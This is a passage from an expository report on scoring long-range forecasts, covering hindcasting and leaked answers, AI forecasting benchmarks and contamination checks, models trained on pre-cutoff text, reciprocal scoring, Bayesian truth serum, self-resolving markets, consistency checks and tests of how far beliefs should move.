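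With the right model for the quantity, the ranges were reasonable at 10 and 25 years, but Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. The 78% in the bottom row is the middle of a very wide spread, so it doesn't show good calibration. The ranges were much too narrow for some series and too wide for others.

Some of that spread would appear even with a perfect model. Each series contains at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. If the two 50-year periods were independent, a perfectly calibrated 68% range would contain the outcome both times in 46% of series, once in 44% and neither time in 10%. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because many went through the same wars and depressions. So 150 years of data from some of the best-documented countries are not enough to show whether a 50-year range is well calibrated.

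This test also relied on hindsight, although no person made the forecasts. Lunsford and West sorted the quantities into steady and drifting using estimates from the whole period, but a forecaster in 1918 would have had to guess which were which. Using the "fades gradually" model on a drifting quantity cut the 25-year success rate from 72% to 40%. The opposite mistake produced ranges so wide that they contained the outcome 98% of the time and were almost useless. Lunsford and West also used the latest revised figures, which nobody had at the time.

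### How leaked answers hide overconfidence

Suppose a trainee gives each of 100 past events a 70% chance of having happened. The trainee half-remembers 25 of them, but only as a vague feeling, and all 25 happened. The trainee knows nothing about the other 75, and 60% of those happened.

| Cases | Number | Came true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not remembered | 75 | 45 (60%) | 0.25 |
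| Half-remembered | 25 | 25 (100%) | 0.09 |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 0.21 |

The trainee looks perfectly calibrated, and 0.21 is the score a well-calibrated forecaster would expect from a hundred 70% forecasts. On questions about 2050, the trainee will have no answers to remember, so their 70% forecasts will come true 60% of the time and score 0.25, no better than answering 50% to every question.

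The share of leaked answers that hides overconfidence completely is

(stated probability − true frequency) ÷ (1 − true frequency)

If forecasts stated at 70% would come true only 60% of the time without leaked answers, leaks on a quarter of the questions (0.1 ÷ 0.4) are enough to hide the gap. At a stated 90%, hiding a 10-point gap takes leaks on half the questions. A smaller share of leaks hides part of the gap.

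Scoring recognised and unrecognised cases separately would reveal the problem, if trainees can tell which are which. Even then, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, an organiser would need about 170 unrecognised cases with a stated probability of 70%. A trainee may also mistake a faint memory for good judgment, so organisers can compare famous cases with obscure ones, or give a second group the questions without the documents. If that group scores almost as well, the good scores didn't come from the documents.

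### Hindsight in the choice of questions

Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a hindcasting exercise, it can affect the person choosing the documents, who may include the one obscure article that turned out to be right. It also affects the review afterwards, when a trainee who said 30% finds the clues obvious. Written forecasts stop trainees from misremembering their numbers, but don't make the clues look less obvious. An organiser could tell half of the trainees a false answer and ask everyone to explain the answer they were given, before revealing which was true. If trainees can explain the false answer just as easily, the clues were weak.

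The choice of questions can distort training more than the choice of documents. Suppose that in 2000 informed people were discussing 200 possible developments, each with a 10% chance of happening by 2025, and 20 of them happened. Someone writing questions today remembers all 20, because they matter now, but only 30 of the 180 that did not happen. The answer to 40% of the resulting questions is "yes". A trainee who correctly says 10% every time gets a worse Brier score (0.33) than one who says 40% (0.24). The exercise would train people to expect such developments four times as often as they occur.

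The remedy is to use every scorable forecast in an old document, or a complete list such as all countries without nuclear weapons. The choice of document can still be biased, since people reprint and quote the forecasters who were right. Questions written before the answers exist avoid this problem more easily. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI systems write 1,499 questions from recent news and company reports in autumn 2025, then collect and store the evidence on each before the answers were known. New forecasters can later use the stored evidence without seeing anything newer. The questions all resolved by the end of that year, but the same approach would work for longer horizons. A good set of AI questions and documents stored in 2026 will give trainees in 2046 a much cleaner exercise than any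 we can build now from 2006 material.

Automated answers need checking too. When an expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand, two of the automatic yes-or-no answers were wrong. If 2% of answers are wrong in this way, 60% forecasts are hardly affected, but events correctly forecast at 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time. A programme focused on rare disasters would then wrongly tell people to raise their 1% forecasts.

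### AI systems with a sealed archive

Developers of AI forecasters now use hindcasting on a large scale, usually calling it "pastcasting". FutureSearch, a company that builds such systems, explains that live questions take months to score, and that developers can't go back and repeat last quarter's live forecasts with different instructions. Past questions allow something closer to a controlled experiment. Bosse and colleagues used their stored evidence in this way to test whether breaking a question into smaller ones helps, and found that it improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

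*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced FutureSearch's main test. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and a frozen archive of 15 million documents, and can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. FutureSearch also splits those scores into calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Grok 4.20 had slightly lower miscalibration than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.003 against 0.005), but only about half its discrimination (0.039 against 0.075). Most of the difference between the systems was in discrimination, which is also the harder skill to teach people.

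The third edition has 2,386 questions, asked as of late April or May 2026 and resolving over the following months. On the yes-or-no questions, FutureSearch's own system scored 0.112, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 and GPT-6 Astra, on a low effort setting, scored 0.137. Claude Opus 5's training data ran into May 2026, so it might have seen some answers. FutureSearch checked for this in four ways:

- It asked the model about six hard-to-guess results from April and May, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. The model got all six wrong.
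- It looked for a bigger advantage on the questions closest to the end of the training data. There was none.
- It looked for an unusual number of near-certain forecasts, and found fewer than for most other models.
- It read the model's reasoning in its largest wins, and found that all the important sources dated from before the forecast.

Together these checks are good evidence against widespread leakage, though each has a gap. A model that had memorised a quarter of the answers would fail to recall any of the six results about 18% of the time. The third check can't detect the trainee in the table above, who half-remembers answers and says 70%. FutureSearch acknowledges that a model with more recent training may have better information about that spring's news and search more skilfully, even if it hasn't learned any outcomes.

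The archive may also leak hints about the answers. Its search tool runs an ordinary present-day web search, then removes every page for which it has no frozen copy. The remaining pages are old, but today's search engine selected and ranked them, and it may favour pages that later events made important.

Another approach is to disguise past events. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) took five real events, including a fight over American tariffs, replaced the names and moved all the dates by up to 180 days. Three AI models then tried to identify each event, and the researchers changed more details if the models came too close. Restoring the real names and dates raised the scores for probabilities by only one point out of 100, so memory of the events seems to have helped little. These scores should be read with caution because they use the absolute difference between forecast and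 outcome, which means that someone who believes an event has a 70% chance does best by saying 100%. The models ranked in the same order under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

Historical cases would be harder to disguise over 25 years. A trainee would probably recognise the spread of the internet under any name, and removing enough detail to prevent this would also remove the facts a good forecaster needs.

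### Models trained only on old text

Giving a language model only old documents may not hide the answers, because its training data can include later events. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found signs that models were using knowledge of later events when predicting companies' risks from old earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. The most thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date.

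Several such models now exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. It also lists two families of models, one with a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024 and another with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could in principle put the same question to every model in a family and measure how accuracy changes with the time between the cutoff and the outcome.

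So far, researchers have mostly measured surprise, meaning how improbable a text is under a model's predictions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured it in bits per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using a model trained on text from before 1931. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of measurement with TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from 1700 to 1913. Surprise was again higher for later events, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

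These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but they don't measure forecasting skill. A model with a 1913 cutoff would give a description of a television broadcast a low probability partly because of the vocabulary. A better test would describe two possible outcomes in equally old-fashioned words and ask for a probability of each, so that calibration could be scored in the usual way. Levine and colleagues plan further tests of how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons.

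Collections of old text can still contain modern information. According to Luo and colleagues, Levine's model correctly named the US president in 1936, and a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Scanned books contain library stamps, catalogue entries and modern editors' notes. Teaching a model to answer questions can add more modern knowledge, because developers normally use examples written by present-day people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues instead built every example answer for TypewriterLM from the words of a historical source.

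The models are also weak. On an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and a smaller modern model got 77%. If TypewriterLM forecast 1950 badly, we couldn't tell whether 1950 was unpredictable from 1913 or the model was too weak to predict it.

Models with a strict cutoff are already useful for checking other models. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models on past economic growth, giving them only a date. On the scale it used, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds of outcome. Models whose cutoff came before the outcomes still scored up to 0.64, because they had general expectations about different dates and eras. A modern model's score of 0.64 on such a test therefore doesn't prove that it memorized the answers. In forecasts of American growth, every estimated advantage from knowledge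 of the future was too small to detect reliably with the available data, so a check that finds no leak may have had too few cases to detect one.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters in late 2026

Because of such leaks, *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters on resolved questions. The stronger evidence comes from questions that were still open when the AI systems answered.

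In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its ongoing test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with a fixed human result. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

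Metaculus runs a contest between people and AI systems on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In August, an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) updates that judgment to "close now", though de Neufville also works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

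So the two are roughly level on ordinary questions, but perhaps not on conditional ones. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at those.

Little of this evidence covers decades. The contests and archives cover questions that resolve within months, and a comparison with superforecasters' answers from 2024 can't yet extend much beyond two years. Bernard and Schoenegger's participants forecast up to about eight years ahead. Only the economic formulas have calibration results at 25 and 50 years. The models trained on old text have also been tested over decades, but only for surprise. No one has tested whether practice on 25-year-old cases improves forecasts for the next 25 years.

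### Whether the past contains anything like advanced AI

The most serious objection is that trainees learn from past cases how often and how fast things change, and advanced AI may not change things at that rate. This would be a problem even if no answers leaked. Open Philanthropy had a milder version of this worry, that old technology forecasts may not be comparable to the forecasts a grantmaker needs. The concern with AI is that no past technology could do most human mental work or help design its own successor.

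Recent experience gives the objection some force. Someone who practised on the technology forecasts of 1967 would learn that most bold predictions fail, and would bring that caution to AI. But Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI in the 18 months to October 2026. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly. In his example, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, that year, and it solved one. However, some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI questions pose any special problem, and a year and a half of surprises can't show which habits will work best over 25 years.

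Many parts of an AI forecast have precedents. Governments have regulated dangerous technologies before, companies have built expensive infrastructure, and workers have lost jobs to machines. Trainees can practise on all of these, but they can't practise deciding how far such precedents apply to AI.

Suppose a forecaster thinks some outcome has a 10% chance if AI develops like earlier technologies and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If they are 80% sure that the precedents apply, their overall forecast is 20%. If they are 50% sure, it is 35%. They might learn from hindcasting that the 10% should have been 5%, which would lower the first forecast to 16%. But they still wouldn't know whether to be 80% or 50% sure that the precedents apply, which affects the forecast much more.

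Trainees can at least practise on periods when the usual pattern broke, such as the decades after 1913. An organiser would have to mix these with quiet periods, or trainees would learn to expect a break every time. Researchers can also create cases that history lacks. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. The researchers can reload an old position, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows, which they can't do with real history. But the game's designers wrote its rules in advance, and people who expect AI to break with the past mostly doubt that we know the rules that govern the real world.

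## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Trainees can check their answers when they practise on past cases, but nobody can yet check a forecast about 2070. An organiser can instead compare that forecast with other people's forecasts, with the same person's answers to related questions, or with that person's later answers to the same question. These comparisons produce scores quickly, but a badly wrong forecast can score well on all of them.

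### Predicting another group's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Karger and colleagues suggest dividing people with good forecasting records into two teams that can't see each other's work. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If the other team is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the right answer.

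In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If all three do the modelling, anyone who switches alone loses the prize, so honest effort is an equilibrium. All three saying zero is also an equilibrium, for the same reason.

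Karger and colleagues remove the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody does. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work to win, as long as they expect careful people to arrive at the same number. That condition is doubtful for AI risk. After weeks of careful work in the adversarial collaboration on AI, the two sides' median forecasts were still more than a hundredfold apart. Someone paid to match a panel drawn from both sides would have to guess who was on it.

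Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using evidence that only they have. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of two people who win money if they give a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx".

With probabilities, the loss can be large. Suppose everyone starts at 10% for some outcome, and each person then privately sees one piece of evidence, which is alarming 80% of the time if the outcome is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. Someone with alarming evidence should put the probability at 31%. But they should expect the others' honest forecasts to average only 13%, because most of the others have probably seen something reassuring. If the organiser pays them for matching that average, they do best to report 13%. Once everybody reasons this way, the reports all move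 back towards 10% and stop reflecting the evidence.

Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start out considering every answer equally likely. Their practical remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the fact helps only if whoever finds it tells the rest and persuades enough of them to move the median.

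### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. On 4 and 5 June 2021, the participants answered ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes, and another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group knew that nobody would score their forecasts. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

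The table gives median errors, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average error, so lower numbers are better. "Central estimates" are the values people thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. "Full distributions" also include four other points, ranging from the value people thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to the value they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

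| Group | People | Central estimates | Full distributions | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central estimates. For full distributions, it was slightly but significantly worse, giving about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary scoring did. This matters for distant questions, where a forecaster's main job is often to estimate the range of possibilities.

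Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite the method Karger and colleagues had proposed, in which people predict the answers of a similar group that is also predicting theirs. Here, the participants predicted the answers of recognised experts, who were being scored on real outcomes and could reasonably be expected to be close to the truth. Lehmann also suspects that skilled forecasters might be better than this sample at coordinating on easy answers.

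The larger gap is between forecasting four weeks ahead and several decades ahead. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-range questions like these, so their median was a good proxy for the price of oil in 26 days, but no panel has a track record on questions about 2070.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters who learn to share the panel's mistakes. Suppose a panel gives 5% to each of many distant events, and 20% of them will eventually happen. A forecaster who also says 5% gets a penalty of zero, while one who says 20% gets a penalty of 0.0225 on every question. When the outcomes arrive, the first forecaster's average Brier score will be 0.1825 and the second's will be a better 0.16, so reciprocal scoring will have ranked them in the wrong order for decades. This is a real concern for AI because the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament,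 an obvious choice for such a panel, greatly underestimated progress.

In their 2022 proposal on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one. A team would estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, then predict another team's estimate, and the second answer could be scored within days. They call this a "silver standard" and want organisers to trust it only where it also predicts objective results. The gap between a trainee's own forecast and their prediction of the other team's is also worth recording. A trainee who says 20% and correctly predicts that the other team will say 5% knows that team's view and disagrees with it. If the trainee expected the other team to say 20% as well, they may have missed something.

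Scores based on other people's forecasts are better established as a way to find good forecasters. According to the newsletter post *the forecasting proficiency test*, they do this almost as well as scores based on outcomes, though usually only with many forecasts. On ordinary questions the crowd's forecast is fairly accurate, so people whose forecasts are close to it tend to be accurate too. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose these scores as one way to judge claims that extend to 2050, but say that a platform should label them provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts.

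### Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward people for honest opinions even when those opinions are unpopular. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. They earn one score for predicting the shares accurately. The other score depends on their own answer:

score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted)

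Suppose a group is asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. The group predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Under Bayesian truth serum, everyone who said yes gets ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Honest answers can score well because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the risk high expects more people to agree than someone who considers it low would predict, and so expects their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) restates Prelec's result that, if everyone else is honest, an honest answer's average score is the amount by which it shifts a peer's beliefs. The proof requires a large group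 whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Other equilibria also exist in which people lie and score just as well.

Most experiments on the serum haven't tested these incentives. Lehmann found that researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, a approach he calls "the intimidation method". This seems to work. In one experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would give away said 77%. People told that honesty would pay said 47%, close to the 44% that others gave when the money was real. In a better test of the scoring itself, people saw their scores but weren't told that honesty paid. They gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names, which Lehmann counts as weak evidence for the serum.

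Peer prediction pays people when their reports fit other people's. In one experiment, participants soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. None of this evidence concerns distant forecasts, where the difficulty is usually ignorance more than dishonesty.

A variation called choice-matching links the distant question to one that resolves soon. Lehmann's example pairs the share of the world's energy that will come from fusion in 2100 with whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Forecasters earn money for their own accuracy on the 2030 question and for the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2100. A sceptic who pretended to be an enthusiast would expect to earn less, because the sceptic thinks enthusiasts will forecast 2030 badly. This works only if people's views on the two questions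 are related. On the AI Digest survey's test questions, people with early and late timelines were about equally accurate, so a forecaster would earn about the same in either group.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own probability.
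2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. A 2% chance gives an average of 50 forecasters.
3. The last few forecasters, say ten, receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns money according to how much closer they moved the market to the last forecast.

A forecaster who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.25 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) + 0.75 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or 0.085, if the last forecast is 25%. If the last forecast is back at 10%, they lose 0.037. The last forecaster has seen everybody else's forecasts, so theirs should be the best available estimate of the truth. They can't exploit their position, because nobody knows who will be last. If everyone repeats the current forecast, they all earn nothing, so this lazy equilibrium is less attractive than in the story of Anna, Bob and Charlie.

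Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if, among other things, everyone starts from the same beliefs and gets separate evidence. These conditions often fail in arguments about AI, where people have the same evidence but start from different beliefs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also questions the design's assumptions that traders don't care about the outcome and that forecasts don't affect it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might be willing to lose a little money to keep the market's estimate of the risk high enough to alarm governments.

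Two experiments compared self-resolving markets with ordinary ones. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found the two practically equal in accuracy. But Lehmann notes that participants spent about ten minutes trading play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and that few passed a test of whether they understood the rules. In the other experiment, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet recommend any of these methods for practical use.

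### Probabilities that have to fit together

The next kind of score needs only one forecaster. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical forecaster who gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A bettor could sell this forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. We therefore know before the election that at least one of the two forecasts is too high.

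For distant questions, the most useful check compares forecasts at several horizons. If an event has a probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues apply this to someone who gives an event a 20% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 80% within 25. If the risk stays at 20% in every five-year period, the chance should be 36% within 10 years (1 − 0.8²) and 67% within 25 (1 − 0.8⁵). The stated forecasts are 14 and 13 percentage points higher.

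That gap is an error only if the forecaster thinks the risk is constant. The stated numbers imply a risk for each period, given that the event hasn't happened before the period starts. For years 6 to 10 it is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. For the next fifteen years it is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, which is about 26% for every five years. So by these numbers, the risk nearly doubles after the first five years and then falls most of the way back. The forecaster could defend that if they expect dangerous AI to arrive in the early 2030s and good safeguards to follow. If they say the risk is "about the same every year", they have contradicted themselves, though we can't tell from the rule which number to change. With a constant risk and a total probability of 80% over 25 years, the probability for the first five years would be 28%, not 20%.

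Forecasts below the constant-risk line can also be sound. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 40% every five years and an even chance that it is zero. Their forecasts should be 20% at 5 years, 32% at 10 and 46% at 25, where the constant-risk line reaches 67%. They fall below the line because each period without the event makes it more likely that the risk was zero all along. Many disputes about AI are similarly about whether a danger exists at all. The only pattern that is always wrong is a forecast that falls as the horizon gets longer.

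An organiser should ask for the three forecasts on different days, so that trainees can't calculate one from another. The organiser can then show each trainee the risk their numbers imply for each period and ask whether they believe it.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders, later forecasts differed from the compounding rule by an average of 8 percentage points. People who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more mostly raised their later forecasts too little. Forecasts by the proliferation experts, the more accurate group, came closest to the rule, but the link between expertise and smaller gaps wasn't statistically significant in the study's regression. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the risk may not have been constant, but they doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022.

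Rounding also makes the measure unreliable. Someone who believed in a steady 4% risk every five years should have answered 4%, 8% and 18%. Rounded to the study's ten-point steps, those answers become 0%, 10% and 20%. If the first answer is zero, the rule predicts zero at every later horizon, so this consistent person would appear to be off by 15 points on average.

In laboratory tests, superforecasters have been at least as consistent as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) cites recent evidence that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and introduces a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and use probability. The questionnaire could help a programme choose forecasters, but teaching people the rules of probability might not make them more accurate.

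Researchers can test AI forecasters much more thoroughly than human ones, because an AI system will answer thousands of related questions without remembering its earlier answers. Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that resolved in mid-2024. On some checks, such as whether conditional probabilities multiply correctly, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. Other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy. The team has also published 3,000 checks on questions that run to 2028, which will show whether the relationship holds over a few years.

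Simple checks have become too easy for the best systems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on them. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* therefore looks for probabilities that are logically possible but make no sense together. For example, a forecaster might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together, these imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

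FutureSearch had an AI reviewer fix inconsistencies in forecasts and measured how far it had to move them. Among nine AI systems, those whose forecasts needed smaller changes were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The reviewer moved the most accurate system's forecasts by an average of 0.96 points per question and the least accurate system's by 2.04. But a capable reviewer may have corrected bad forecasts as well as inconsistent ones, so part of the correlation could come from agreement with the reviewer. FutureSearch also warns that an AI that always answered 50% would be perfectly consistent but useless.

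The correlations don't mean that forcing forecasts to be consistent will improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a system that did this, and its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it was designed for but no more accurate. The repairs in FutureSearch's test improved all nine systems' Brier scores, but by at most about 0.003, and only four of the improvements were statistically significant. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on forecasts from GPT-5.1. The last column of the table covers answers that should add up to 100%.

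| Method | Brier score | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers as little as possible until they fit | 2.8% better | 100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | 4.0% worse | 100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts on each question | 6.6% better | 42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | 9.3% better | 86% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell to 2.7%. When two forecasts conflict, we can't tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong, but we might be able to from the reasons behind them. A trainer who finds a conflict should therefore go back to the trainee's written reasons before changing any number. Plain averaging achieved most of the gain in accuracy, so a trainee could also answer the same question from scratch on several days and take the mean.

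Training on outcomes can also make a model's forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast, and the model's inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although it got worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The effect of forecasting skill on consistency may therefore be stronger than the reverse.

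### How far a belief should move

The last kind of score uses successive forecasts by the same person. A forecaster who says 20% today but expects to say 30% next year already has a reason to say 30% now. The averaging rule for conditional forecasts applies here too, so a sound forecaster may know that their forecast will change but can't predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test that needs no outcome. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the Brier score. For someone who updates correctly from a sound starting belief, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The earlier proxy question, which had a 30% chance of moving a forecast from 9.5% up to 20% and a 70% chance of moving it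 down to 5%, confirms this:

- Expected movement: 0.3 × 0.105² + 0.7 × 0.045² = 0.0047.
- Expected fall in uncertainty: 0.0860 − 0.0813 = 0.0047.

Large changes of mind should, on average, leave a person more certain. The table shows three invented forecasters who estimated each year how likely the same event was to happen by 2050.

| Yearly forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
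|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 30%, 50%, 30% | 0.160 | 0 | +0.160 |
| 30%, 10%, 35%, 20%, 5% | 0.148 | 0.163 | −0.015 |
| 30%, 20%, 12%, 6%, 3% | 0.021 | 0.181 | −0.160 |

The forecaster in the top row may be overreacting to each year's news. The forecaster in the bottom row grew very sure through small steps in the same direction, and may have been too slow to accept what the evidence already implied.

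A forecast that reverses or declines steadily may still be sound. Reversals can happen because real news sometimes reverses itself. A steady decline is normal when an event can happen on any day and hasn't yet, because a sound forecaster lowers the probability a little each year the event doesn't occur and raises it to 100% in the rare year when it does. Looking only at questions that are still open would leave out those jumps and make good forecasters look slow to update.

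A single series of forecasts is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment unless it is extreme. Someone who starts at 30% should expect total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. Moving between 30% and 50% every year adds 0.04 a year, so the total reaches 0.21 in just over five years. After fifty years it reaches 2.0, and even then we could conclude only that a sound forecaster would move that much no more than about one time in ten. An organiser therefore needs to average the difference between actual and expected movement over many people and unrelated questions.

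A careless trainee can look like one who overreacts. If a trainee's forecast varies by about five points from one day to the next for no reason, each new forecast adds roughly 0.005 to the measured movement. After 40 monthly forecasts that comes to 0.2, almost as much as the whole movement expected from a starting forecast of 30%. A trainee can also pass the test by never changing their forecast, since movement and the fall in uncertainty are then both zero. Organisers should therefore combine the test with conditional forecasts, which show whether a trainee kept the same forecast after saying they would change it.

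### Revisions of AI timelines

Between two large surveys of AI researchers, a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report this shift and note that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. The shift can't show that the researchers should have predicted it.

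The movement test applies to probabilities, and a median date can shift a lot even when the probabilities barely change. The second survey's median implies a 50% chance by 2047. If the first survey's respondents would have given 40% for the same year, the movement is only 0.01, out of the 0.24 that someone starting at 40% should expect before the answer is known.

Median dates can also move predictably without any mistake by the forecaster. Someone who gives AI a constant 5% chance of reaching a milestone each year will always put the median about 13.5 years away, so their date predictably moves a year later with each year that the milestone isn't reached. The passing of time alone can't explain a shift towards earlier dates, but the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may explain it.

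The surveys also drew separate samples of researchers, so the median could have moved even if no individual changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues say that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole revision. When the surveys asked about the full automation of labour, the median moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update can't simply extend this series, because the institute surveyed a different panel and asked about milestones such as the length of software task that a model can complete. METR also published new results while the survey was open, so two people who would have reacted identically to them might have given different dates if one answered before the results and the other after. The institute surveys its panel every month, so it could apply the test properly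 by tracking each member's probability for a fixed milestone and year.

Even a run of revisions in the same direction is weak evidence. If each revision were equally likely to move the forecast date earlier or later, four in a row would all go the same way one time in eight. Surveys, markets and models also respond to the same AI releases, so their agreement doesn't provide several independent tests.

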